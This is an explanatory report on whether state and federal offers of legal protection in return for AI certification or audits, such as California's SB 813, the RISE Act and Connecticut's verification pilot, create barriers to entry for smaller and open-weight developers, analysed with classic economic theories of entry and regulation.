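# Legal protection in exchange for oversight as a barrier to entry for smaller AI developers

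## What developers are offered in return for oversight, and what counts as a barrier to entry

In an oversight-for-relief bargain, an AI developer accepts testing, certification, audit or disclosure in return for legal protection or relief from other rules. Since 2025, lawmakers in several American states and in Congress have drafted bills offering such bargains. Supporters expect them to bring outside scrutiny to an industry that few officials have the expertise to inspect. Critics suspect that they favor the largest companies, which can spread the cost of scrutiny over more sales and have more lawsuits to fear. Whether the critics are right depends first on what developers get, which varies widely among the bills.

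The text of California's Senate Bill 813 moved from one end of the range of protections offered to developers nearly to the other. Under the version of March 26, 2025, the state's attorney general would approve private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, or MROs. An MRO would examine an AI model, or an application that uses one, and certify that the developer had exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices. If the product later injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would serve as an affirmative defense, which defeats a claim once the defendant proves it, even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. The defense would cover all such claims except those of intentional misconduct. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a California Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, called the result "near total immunity".

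### How SB 813 lost its shield

SB 813 was originally a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the AI text replaced the original in March 2025. State Senator Jerry McNerney authored the AI bill. Its sponsor, which in California means the outside group that promotes a bill, was Fathom, a nonprofit that hoped to become an MRO itself.

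The original shield, an affirmative defense, lasted about five weeks. At the April hearing, McNerney agreed to replace it with a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the court would assume the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff's evidence showed otherwise. The amended May text also protected only the developer, while the March text had covered anyone a plaintiff might sue over a certified product, including a company that merely used it. The bill then stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee on May 23, according to the legislative history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813*.

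When McNerney revived the bill in January 2026, it no longer included the presumption. A new state commission would designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), the new name for MROs, to certify models and applications, but certification would carry no protection in court. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, had opposed the bill when it offered legal protection, and it opposed this version too. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces one of its complaints, that the framework "lacks clear incentives". The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7.

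By June the plan was for a seven-member standards commission, with one seat for a business with more than 100 workers and another for a business with fewer. It would write two tiers of standards, a minimum tier for compliance with state law and an advanced tier for developers who wanted to show that they exceeded the minimum. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the July hearing, contains no liability shield either, but it does include an amendment on how much an audit counts in court, which became law.

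Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. By the end of the summer, the bill no longer included the commission or the two tiers. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to develop the criteria and application requirements for IVOs. No developer has to hire one. In a suit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard that the agency has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

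The shield for certified developers appeared only in a draft of SB 813, but readers who look the bill up may think it is still there because some summaries describe earlier versions. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, a bill tracker, pairs the 2026 title with a summary of the 2025 presumption. GovBuddy prints the final text beneath a summary of the abandoned commission. Even the Senate's floor analysis of January 2026 carried over a fiscal estimate for the presumption, although McNerney had just deleted that provision.

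The drafts still matter because they show what supporters thought a developer would want in exchange for inspection, and because the same debate continues over other bills, including Illinois's SB 3444 and the federal FRONTIER Act.

### What each form of relief changes in a lawsuit

Immunity is the strongest protection a legislature can offer. A defendant with immunity owes nothing for the conduct it covers, and a judge can often end the case before anyone weighs how careful the defendant was. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act; U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025, would give AI developers immunity only for errors their products make while a "learned professional" uses them to serve a client. A learned professional is a licensed practitioner with a duty of care, such as a doctor or a lawyer. The immunity would not apply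 when a consumer asks a chatbot for medical advice at home.

To receive the immunity, a developer must disclose information about its product, but it doesn't need certification. Before release, it must publish a model card, which is a technical document covering training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, limitations and safeguards. It must also publish the model specification, the instructions that set the product's behavior, including the system prompt that users never see. It may redact trade secrets only if they have no bearing on safety, and it must give a written reason for each redaction. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failure modes. The developer has 30 days to update all these documents after a new version or the discovery of a serious new failure. If it misses the deadline and the lapse causes harm, it loses the immunity for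 that harm.

An affirmative defense requires more of the defendant, who has to raise and prove it. Under the March 2025 text of SB 813, the defendant only had to prove that the certificate was in force at the time of the injury. The Judiciary Committee's staff gave the example of a company that buys a certified self-driving application for its fleet, notices serious safety problems, and sends the vehicles out anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from either the fleet company or the developer, because neither had intended the death.

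The same example shows that a protection's legal label is a poor guide to its strength. RISE Act immunity does not cover reckless conduct. The SB 813 defense, though nominally weaker, did cover it for the claims it applied to, and excluded only intentional conduct.

Under the rebuttable presumption of May 2025, the pedestrian's family would have had a case, and the fleet company would have had no special protection. To overcome the developer's presumption, the family would have needed "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption" (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). This would have added little to their burden, because a plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case must produce evidence of carelessness anyway. Nor would the presumption have helped the developer much against a strict product liability claim, which depends on whether the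 product was defective, not on how careful the maker was. It would more likely have helped in settlement talks and affected what insurers charge. The committee's staff did not expect it to prevent trials. They thought it might encourage additional suits and make them more complex, which would be hard on a defendant with a small legal budget.

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is hard to rank against the other forms of protection. In the RISE Act it makes the immunity work, because most injury claims arise under state law and a federal immunity has to override them, though claims of fraud and knowing misrepresentation survive. A preemption clause without immunity may free a developer from a state's testing or disclosure rules but leave ordinary injury suits unaffected. For a company that expects to be in court often, that is less useful than an affirmative defense.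 For a small company that has never been sued but sells in thirty states, it could be worth more than all the other forms combined. TechNet's objection to SB 813 in 2026 was partly that a developer might have to satisfy several states' different standards of best practice, since Ohio had a proposal for IVOs and Connecticut had a pilot.

The weakest protection in the range is a rule about evidence. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates one through a pilot program that runs from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve at most five IVOs. Each IVO applicant proposes which risks it will check for, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it. A developer whose model passes may present the verification as evidence in a private suit over injury or property damage, if the suit concerns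 a risk within the scope that the state approved. The verification is inadmissible in an enforcement action by the attorney general or a state agency. The developer also loses the right to use it by acting recklessly, misleading the IVO or ignoring a correction that the IVO ordered.

Fathom called this "evidentiary support" and a meaningful incentive to take part, but it does not seem like a large one. California's trial lawyers had pointed out a year earlier, in opposing SB 813, that a company that meets a sound industry standard can already argue in court that it took reasonable care, and a jury can already believe it. A statute that admits such evidence therefore adds little to the argument a developer could already make. The same is true of the wording "relevant to, but not conclusive of" in the California law.

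Connecticut's approach seems to have partly resembled California's. An earlier version of the state's AI bill, SB 5, included a safe harbor program. A safe harbor protects a party from some liability if it meets stated conditions. Companies that used AI and followed the program's guidelines would gain some protection from the state's privacy and unfair-trade laws (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The pilot took a different route into law. Legislators first passed it in SB 5, then repealed that section and reenacted it in similar form, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis of the later bill.

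| Bargain | Who may join | What they must do | What they receive | Does size matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 draft | Developers of models or applications in use in California | Obtain an MRO's certificate | Affirmative defense to injury and property claims, for any defendant | No threshold |
| SB 813, May 2025 draft | The same | The same | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, for the developer only | No threshold |
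| SB 813, as signed in 2026 | Any developer, deployer or operator of AI | Undergo an audit under an identified standard | The audit is relevant evidence in court, but not conclusive | No threshold |
| RISE Act, 2025 bill | Developers of products that licensed professionals use | Publish and update a model card and specification; document known limits | Immunity for errors, short of recklessness | No threshold, but peers' practice sets the bar for model cards |
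| Connecticut pilot | Anyone who seeks verification of an AI model | Pass an IVO's review; carry out its corrections | Verification is admissible in private injury and property suits | No threshold |

As the last column shows, none of these bargains has a size threshold. In 2025, SB 813 defined a developer as anyone who develops a model or application deployed in the state, and an application as software that uses AI models for tasks that typically require human intelligence. That definition covered both OpenAI and a two-person company with a scheduling assistant.

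Mandatory audit laws, by contrast, can exempt smaller developers. Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in 2026, requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), but only of those with annual revenue above $500 million. Drafters have to decide whom to exempt from a duty, but they can leave an offer of legal protection open to every developer. Such an offer is still not equally useful to all of them, and the argument about barriers to entry starts from that difference.

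### Fixed costs, and two definitions of a barrier

A fixed cost hardly changes with how much a company sells, while a variable cost rises with each sale. Writing a model card is a fixed cost because the document takes about as long for a product with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million. Answering users' incident reports is mostly a variable cost because more users send more reports.

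Certification is largely a fixed cost, but for AI it recurs with every significant release. The April 2025 amendments to SB 813 clarified that MROs would certify particular models and applications, not companies, and each MRO had to specify which updates would require a new certificate. Connecticut's IVOs must likewise have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change in its training data, deployment context or intended use. A young company that changes its product every few weeks could therefore face more certification work than an established one with a stable product line, and have only a fraction of the revenue to pay for it.

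In the ordinary sense, a barrier to entry is a cost or condition that makes it harder for a new company to enter a market than for an established one to stay. Economists have never agreed on a more exact definition, and whether the cost of oversight counts as a barrier depends on which of two classic definitions is used.

Joe Bain's *Barriers to New Competition* (1956) defines a barrier to entry as any advantage that lets established sellers keep prices above the competitive level for a long time without attracting new firms. Economies of scale qualify. Under this definition, a certification fee is a barrier if only companies with large sales can afford it and they can charge more as a result, even though every company pays the same fee.

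George Stigler, in *The Organization of Industry* (1968), defined a barrier to entry more narrowly, as a cost that a firm must bear to enter an industry and that the firms already in it do not bear. A certification fee that everyone must pay is not a barrier in Stigler's sense, even if a small company struggles to pay it. It becomes one if the incumbents, the companies already in the market, avoid it. This could happen if a legislature exempted existing models, or if verifiers based their standards on procedures that the incumbents already have and a newcomer would have to create.

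The RISE Act contains a small example of that second possibility. A model card counts only if the developer writes it at least as rigorously as its industry peers do. Among those peers, the leading labs have the largest documentation staffs. Even without any lobbying by these labs, each improvement in their practice could raise the standard that a newcomer has to meet before it gets any immunity.

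Both definitions need adjusting for a voluntary scheme. Developers don't need a certificate to operate in California or Connecticut, so any barrier would have to be indirect. Hospitals or insurers might refuse uncertified products, or a newcomer without a certificate might face legal risks that a certified rival avoids. The size of that legal disadvantage depends on how much protection certification gives. Under the March 2025 draft of SB 813, a company without a certificate would have faced injury claims that a certified rival could defeat with a single document. Under the law that Newsom signed, certification only gives the rival one more piece of evidence to show a jury. Arguments that fit the draft may therefore barely apply to the signed law.

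### Four markets

"Entry" also means different things in different parts of the industry, and a rule can make entry harder in one part and easier in another.

Few companies compete in the market for frontier models, where the cost of an audit should be compared with the cost of the computing power that any newcomer must buy. Below it is a wider market for smaller models and for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. If someone other than the developer modifies a certified model, it is unclear who would seek a new certificate.

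The third market is applications. Companies in it usually build on a model that someone else trained, and they are often the ones that deal with the person who gets hurt. They may also struggle to meet the conditions of some of the bargains on offer. The RISE Act counts as a developer any company that sells an AI product under its own brand, even if another firm made the underlying technology. To earn immunity, that company would have to publish the sources of the training data and any guiding document that shaped the model's training. A startup that rents a model from a large lab may have neither, and would depend on the lab to release them.

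So far, few organizations offer verification. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups described the existing supply of AI auditors as "virtually non-existent". In 2025 Fathom estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, could qualify as MROs, and a coalition of consumer and children's advocates doubted whether anyone but Fathom could. Connecticut's limit of five is itself a barrier to entry for verifiers. If verifiers are scarce, they can charge more and keep clients waiting, which will hurt developers with little cash first. More competition among verifiers should lower prices, according to the theory of regulatory markets, in which governments license private regulators that compete for clients. But the Judiciary Committee's staff feared that MROs would compete for business by lowering their standards. A startup can afford a certificate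 from a lax verifier, but the public then gives up legal claims in exchange for little inspection.

The March 2025 draft of SB 813 would have helped newcomers in the market for applications while strengthening incumbents in the market for models. Its defense covered any defendant if a certified model had caused the damage. A startup that built on a large lab's certified model would therefore have gained protection without paying for its own certificate. But it would also have had a strong reason to avoid an uncertified model from a smaller developer, even if that model was better or cheaper.

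## The economists' argument: fixed costs and protection that grows with sales

Suppose that a legislature offers every developer less liability if it pays for certification. The certificate costs about the same however much the developer sells, but the protection is worth more to a company with more customers, because it expects more claims. A large developer may therefore profit from an offer that a small one is better off refusing, even if nobody intended that result.

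Let F be the yearly cost of certification, which is the same for every developer. Let q be a developer's yearly sales, l the liability it expects per dollar of sales (judgments, settlements and legal fees), and r the share of that liability that the legal protection removes. A developer that joins saves r × l × q and pays F. It gains only if r × l × q is larger than F, so its sales must exceed

F / (r × l)

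which is the break-even size. The figures in the table below are illustrative and do not describe any real market. F is $5 million, l is 2% and r is one half, so the break-even size is $500 million in sales.

| Yearly sales | Liability if it stays out | Liability plus certificate if it joins | Cheaper choice | Cost as a share of sales, optional scheme | Cost as a share of sales, mandatory scheme |
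|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $5.5 million | Stay out | 2% | 11% |
| $500 million | $10 million | $10 million | Either | 2% | 2% |
| $2 billion | $40 million | $25 million | Join | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| $20 billion | $400 million | $205 million | Join | 1.03% | 1.03% |

The $20 billion company gains $195 million a year by joining. The $50 million company would lose $4.5 million, so it stays out and still pays 2% of sales in liability costs. The larger company used to pay 2% too, but now pays about half that, because joining cut its liability costs by 1% of sales.

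Because liability rises with each sale, it affects prices much as the cost of materials does. The certified company can charge half a cent less per dollar and still gain, while the small company can match the cut only by reducing its margin. Or the certified company can keep its prices the same and spend the $195 million on research. In effect, the certificate substitutes a fixed cost for one that grows with sales, which creates an economy of scale. That is a barrier to entry by Bain's definition but not by Stigler's, since the certificate costs every company the same. Part of the saving may also come from injured people who no longer receive compensation, unless certification prevents their injuries.

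A high break-even size means that few companies will want the certificate, but it doesn't measure the harm to the rest, which depends on r × l. If the protection removes only 5% of liability, for example, the break-even size rises to $5 billion and far fewer companies join. However, the disadvantage of staying out falls from 1% of sales to 0.1%.

The arithmetic also assumes that liability is proportional to sales. If defending a lawsuit costs a small company as much as a large one, protection is worth more to the small company than the table shows. This is one of the main replies from defenders of these bargains.

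### Small companies that could not pay anyway

Some small companies may value protection even less than the table suggests, because they could never pay a large judgment. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed people and companies that can cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 in assets would lose no more from a $100,000 judgment than from a $30,000 one. That person will take too many risks and too little care, and has little reason to buy insurance, because seven-tenths of the premium for full coverage of the $100,000 would go toward the $70,000 they would never have paid.

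Two AI developers might each have a 1% chance per year of causing $200 million of harm. One has billions in assets, so its expected loss is $2 million a year. The other is a startup with $10 million, which is the most it can lose, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year. Protection that halves these expected losses is worth $1 million a year to the large developer and $50,000 to the startup, although both pose the same risk.

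This strengthens the prediction that small companies won't join, but it weakens the complaint that they suffer by staying out. A startup that can't pay large judgments already had an advantage over richer rivals. It loses some of that advantage when those rivals gain legal protection, but only because they no longer pay for harms that it would not have paid for either.

Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence rules, where a company that takes proper care owes nothing, than under strict liability, where care only makes an accident less likely. Founders may also fear bankruptcy more than the simple model implies, since they would lose the company they built.

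Lawmakers who worry that some defendants cannot pay damages might create a more direct barrier to entry by requiring developers to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell gave the example of a chemical plant where an accident could cost several million dollars, but the expected loss is about $100,000 because an accident is unlikely. Requiring every operator to have $2 million would exclude some who would willingly pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005) later examined asset requirements in a model of individuals and expected many of its conclusions to hold for companies.

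### When every developer needs a certificate

If certification is mandatory, the $50 million company spends 11% of its sales on liability and certification, while the $20 billion company still spends about 1% (last column of the table). The small company's disadvantage grows from about one percentage point under the optional scheme to about ten, even though it now gets the same legal protection as its rival.

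A company that has yet to sell anything is in a worse position still, because it can't resell its certificate if the product fails. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a theoretical proposal for making developers compete to exceed a safety threshold, simply assumes that compliance costs are sunk.

If one newcomer in ten survives and each must pay $5 million for certification before its first sale, investors need to recover $50 million from each survivor to cover that cost alone. Under an optional scheme, a newcomer can delay certification until its sales justify the expense.

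Waiting for approval also costs money. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a regulator approve frontier models before release, as aviation officials approve aircraft. The developer would run agreed tests and use the results to argue that the model is safe. The regulator would repeat a sample of the tests and review all the evidence. If the developer changed the model to fix a problem, it would have to redo much of the testing, though it could save time by submitting results as they came in. *Certified Safe* also notes that automated tests may be cheap to repeat, because much of the expense is in setting them up. That would help a company that tests ten models with the same equipment more than a newcomer with one.

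Engine Advocacy (2023), a nonprofit that represents startups in policy debates, reports that the average startup at the seed stage, the first round of outside funding, has about $55,000 a month to operate on. During a three-month review, that startup would spend $165,000 before the product earned anything. The illustrative $5 million certificate would equal more than seven years of spending at that rate. A large developer might lose more revenue during the same delay, but it would still have other products on sale.

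### How an optional certificate becomes compulsory

Developers in California and Connecticut can avoid these costs by not seeking certification. But this option helps them little if courts, insurers and customers come to expect a certificate.

In court, the change could come from the standard of care, the level of caution the law expects of a reasonable company. As California's trial lawyers told the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a company can already cite a certifier's standards in its own defense. But a plaintiff could cite the same standards against a company that had never tried to meet them, and that argument would become more persuasive as more of the company's competitors tried to do so.

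Insurers have their own reason to ask for a certificate. In Shavell's model, they tie premiums to a customer's precautions when they can check those precautions cheaply. Few insurers can judge the safety of an AI model, but any insurer can check whether it has a certificate, so they might charge uncertified developers more or refuse to cover them.

Customers may matter most. The Judiciary Committee's staff suggested that the trust of consumers, businesses and government purchasing officers might be enough reward for getting certified, without any legal protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments require audits when they buy frontier AI, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defense, and that they require frontier companies selling to them to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. Some of the paper's contributors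 work for organizations that could benefit, including Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company. The proposal covers only companies whose systems are within about a year of the state of the art, but a hospital that gets used to asking large developers for an audit might start asking small ones too.

Suppose the $50 million company earns $6 million a year in profit from hospitals, and all of those hospitals begin to require a certificate. The company will now pay for one, since losing $4.5 million is better than losing $6 million. An official counting certificates would see a small company joining a voluntary scheme and might wrongly conclude that the scheme had made it better off.

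Government pressure can have the same effect. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary federal evaluations of frontier models. When Anthropic then moved to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting the models down. Fable returned weeks later with new restrictions. Londoño (2026) called the result "a licensing system in disguise" in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. The episode shows that voluntary testing can quickly become compulsory, but it is weak evidence of a barrier to entry because the pressure fell on one of the largest developers.

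The Reason Foundation, also libertarian, describes a slower version of this change in *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*. It was fairly sympathetic to SB 813, but warned against giving coercive power to bodies that were supposed to be voluntary. Its example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The authority grew out of voluntary associations, to which the federal government gradually delegated the power to make and enforce rules.

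### Raising rivals' costs

A large company might welcome compulsory certification even though it has to pay for it. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared raising competitors' costs with selling below cost to drive them out. A company that sells below cost loses money at once, and usually more than its smaller competitors do. Raising competitors' costs avoids that loss and can be profitable even if they survive, because rivals with higher costs sell less and prices rise. Salop and Scheffman noted that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

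Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors that accept the market price. When the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit) goes up, the fringe supplies less, and more customers are left for the dominant firm. At its old level of output, the dominant firm can then raise its price by

(increase in the fringe's marginal cost) / (1 + e / ((1 − s) × f))

where e measures how strongly customers react to price, f how strongly the fringe's supply does, and s is the dominant firm's market share. The strategy pays if this price increase exceeds the increase in the dominant firm's own average cost. For illustration, let s be 60%, e be 0.5 and f be 1. A rule that adds nine cents to the fringe's marginal cost then lets the dominant firm charge four cents more, so it gains if its own average cost rises by less than four cents.

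A certification fee does not fit this formula neatly, because it does not change the cost of serving one more customer. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that earlier theory concentrated on variable costs. A fixed fee affects competition when it leads a small company to close or decide not to enter. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz observed in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (1984) that a potential entrant bases its decision on average cost, which includes such fees. This suggests that a certification requirement would raise prices only after it had reduced the number of competitors.

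An optional bargain lowers the large company's costs and leaves its rivals' costs unchanged, so customers may pay less at first. The theory of raising rivals' costs applies to these bargains mainly if the certificate becomes compulsory in practice.

Salop and colleagues also suggested a way to test whether companies seek a regulation for profit. If the rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs in a way that benefits its supporters, the profit explanation fails. If it could, that explanation is possible but unproved, because a rule can both protect the public and enrich some producers. In 1984 they knew of very little empirical work that separated the two explanations.

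### Stigler's theory of why industries seek regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler proposed that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. He listed four favors an industry may want from the state: money, control over new rivals' entry, rules that hamper substitutes or promote complementary products, and help in fixing prices. He expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry.

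Stigler argued that industries often prefer control over entry to money because a subsidy attracts newcomers, who then take a share of it. American oil refiners, he said, preferred import quotas to cash because they would have had to divide the cash with every new refinery. Legal protection for all AI developers would be like the cash, since newcomers would benefit too. Protection worth its cost only to companies with more than $500 million in sales is closer to the quotas.

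Stigler supported the theory with cases from several industries. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Would-be trucking companies filed more than 5,000 applications a year for federal certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling. He also compared state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

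Stigler's paper also contains evidence that small companies can benefit from regulation. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest could import only 3.8%. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market. Legislators who exempt small AI developers from a duty may be responding to similar influence.

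Stigler's evidence was thin, according to an essay in ProMarket. His statistics were basic, and he claimed only a "modicum" of support for the theory. Within about fifteen years, the United States also abolished much of its regulation of entry and prices in trucking, airlines, natural gas and telecommunications.

SB 813 also fits the theory poorly, because technology trade groups opposed the bill even when it offered their members strong legal protection. Stigler applied his theory to occupations as well as industries, so one could say that would-be certifiers such as Fathom were the ones seeking regulation, but that would not explain why AI companies turned down an offer that should have favored the largest of them.

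### Who applies the argument to AI

Several writers use parts of this reasoning against AI regulation, though often against rules that offer no legal protection in return. Lyons (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argued in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that large technology companies can absorb the cost of testing, audits, lawyers and insurance, while startups and nonprofits generally cannot. He mainly criticized Colorado's AI Act, which imposed a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. Companies that complied would get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which Lyons treated as a meager return for the effort. He objected to the special duty and wanted states to apply their ordinary laws to AI instead.

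Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, made a similar argument against mandatory federal approval of new models. He wrote that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI could bear the cost of review before release more easily than startups, and that licensing would also push developers toward similar products. He preferred that companies police themselves, with lawsuits to punish failures and gradually produce industry standards. Lyons did not discuss relief bargains in either article. But a broad liability shield would block many of the lawsuits he relies on, so opponents of such a shield could draw on his reasoning for a second argument besides the one about costs. He did not estimate compliance costs.

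Engine Advocacy has a direct interest in the question because it works with startups that build or use AI. In its 2023 comments to the Department of Commerce, it argued that AI development already favors companies with money for data and computing power. It said further costs would force startups to accept lower profit margins or raise prices, and customers might then turn to larger companies. Engine warned that mandatory certification would create a "regulatory moat" around established companies. Yet it recommended voluntary certification with a safe harbor, which also offers legal protection in exchange for oversight, and cited safe harbors in children's privacy and cybersecurity law as models.

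Engine's position is consistent, since a small company in the illustrative table is much better off with a disadvantage of one percentage point than with one of ten. But making certification voluntary does not lower its cost, and a safe harbor that startups cannot afford would mostly protect their larger competitors. Engine's position makes most sense if certificates are cheap or if unprotected lawsuits are especially expensive for startups.

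Academic authors sometimes repeat the claim about compliance costs without testing it. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) cites earlier work for the idea that these costs can reinforce concentration, but its own model concerns customers who find it expensive to switch AI vendors and so have little power to make those vendors reduce risks.

### When the argument fails

Certification will rarely decide whether a newcomer enters if it is cheap compared with everything else the newcomer must buy. A $5 million certificate would add only 0.5% to the initial costs of a company that needs $1 billion of computing power to train a frontier model. If the company succeeded, its sales would probably soon pass the break-even size. For an application startup that needs $10 million to launch, the same certificate would raise initial costs by half. The argument is therefore much stronger for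 applications than for frontier models, unless verifiers charge application companies far less.

They might well do so, and the argument is also weaker if certification costs grow with the size of the developer. If the fee were a fixed percentage of sales, there would be no break-even size, and every developer facing the same liability rate would have the same reason to join. Even without a percentage fee, a thorough audit should cost less at a small company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and examine the whole organization, including its information security, internal use of AI and records of safety decisions. That is less work at a company with twelve employees than at one with thousands. The fee also does not have to shrink in proportion to sales. The $50 million company in the table has one four-hundredth of the largest company's sales, but it would break even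 if its certificate cost one-tenth as much.

The argument also fails if the legal protection is worth little to any company. If it removed only 1% of expected liability, even the $20 billion company would save only $4 million, so the protection alone would not justify buying a $5 million certificate. The law that Newsom signed may be close to this case, since it makes an audit only one piece of evidence among others. A small developer could still face the full cost if its customers insisted on certification, but that would be because of customer demand rather than the state's legal protection.

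Protection also has little value if developers do not fear lawsuits. In *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, published in The Dispatch, the policy researcher Anton Leicht pointed out that private oversight appeals to careful developers only if they expect courts to treat them unpredictably or harshly. He also doubted that lawsuits worry the leading developers much, since many of them believe their technology will soon transform the world and make them far richer.

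## The objection from open-source developers

Cheap certificates would answer much of the economists' argument, but developers of open-weight models would still have a problem, because certification usually assumes that a developer keeps control of its model after release. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, correct a fault for every customer at once and cut off anyone who breaks its terms. A group that publishes weights can't do any of this with copies that other people have downloaded.

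The drafts of SB 813 depended on that control. Under the March 2025 version, MROs had to check developers' practices before and after deployment, collect incident reports from them, and deal with any that stopped complying, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The version that the Assembly privacy committee analyzed in July 2026 called for standards on whether a model "in operation" needed ongoing monitoring. Under the signed text, which GovBuddy reproduces, IVOs are still expected to be able to assess "an AI system or model in operation". A group that only publishes weights doesn't operate the model and often doesn't know who does.

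A publisher could try to recover some control through its license, for example by requiring users to report accidents and install updates. But it would have to find the users who ignored the terms, and it would have little to threaten them with, because open-source licenses are normally perpetual and irrevocable so that programmers can build on shared work without fear of losing it. GitHub, a platform for sharing code, made this point in June 2026 together with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the Mozilla Corporation and the model developer Black Forest Labs, when they objected to a proposed change to California's AI Transparency Act. The change would have made developers revoke the licenses of users who failed to meet certain obligations. That law deals with labels on AI-generated content, but an IVO that wanted a publisher to police its users would face the same problem.

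Withdrawing a model's certificate also doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. The March 2025 draft required MROs to decertify models that no longer met their standards. A company running a downloaded copy could therefore have suddenly lost its legal defense, even though its copy hadn't changed, and perhaps without being told.

Open models also raise the question of who would pay for a certificate. A publisher may earn nothing from a release and still face claims over what other people do with it. Companies that host the model can earn money from it, but Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes how any company with servers can do this, so competition pushes the price toward the cost of computing. One host could pay for a certificate, but under the March 2025 draft the defense came with the model, so rival hosts would have had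 it for free, and each would have preferred to wait for another to pay. A foundation or a public grant could solve this, but none of the drafts provided one.

Another concern is the number of versions. Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight AI. If only one in a hundred needed a certificate, verifiers would have to conduct 2,000 reviews, or 400 each under Connecticut's limit of five verifiers.

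### A university, a startup and a hospital

Suppose a university group trains a small language model on medical text and publishes the weights. A startup fine-tunes the model, training it further on a narrower set of examples, to write instructions for patients going home. A hospital runs the startup's version, which tells a patient to take twice the correct dose. The patient is injured and sues all three.

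The university group could have applied for a certificate under the 2025 drafts of SB 813. It would have had to pay for this from a research grant, since the downloads are free. An MRO could easily have tested the weights before release. Incident reporting would have been harder, because it depends on people the group may never have met. And once the doctoral students who built the model had graduated, the group might have had nobody left to answer the MRO's questions.

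The university's certificate would have covered the startup's version only if the startup's changes fell below the MRO's threshold for recertification. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safety features, so a careful MRO would probably have set that threshold low. The startup would then have had to pay for its own certificate for a model it had only partly trained.

An open release might help here. If the university also published its data sources and training methods, the startup could use them for both the verifier and a RISE Act model card, without asking a large lab. But many developers publish weights without the data, and the startup could not tell from the weights alone what went into them.

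The hospital could not have sought a certificate for a product it only used. It would probably have paid part of the cost anyway through the startup's price. If it had fine-tuned the model again on its own records, it would have become a developer too and might have needed a third certificate.

The table assumes that the startup's version has a current certificate or, under the signed law, a recent audit.

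| Defendant | March 2025 draft | May 2025 draft | Law signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Affirmative defense | Unclear, since it developed the original and not the certified version | Can cite the audit as evidence |
| Startup | Affirmative defense | Presumption of reasonable care | Can cite the audit as evidence |
| Hospital | Affirmative defense | No protection | Can cite the audit as evidence |

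Under the March draft, if only the university's original model had a certificate, all three defendants would instead have had reason to argue that it caused the error, while the patient would have had reason to blame the fine-tuning. Experts can disagree about the cause for a long time, and a startup may not survive the legal costs.

The signed law mostly avoids this dispute. It makes an audit relevant in suits over the "development, modification, or use" of AI and leaves the jury to decide how far an audit of the original model applies to a modified copy, so nobody has to determine exactly when a certificate lapses. The weakest form of protection therefore suits open-weight models best.

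### What open-source organizations have objected to

The best-known objections from open-source advocates concern other laws. The Judiciary Committee's April 2025 list of supporters and opponents of SB 813 included none of the main open-source organizations.

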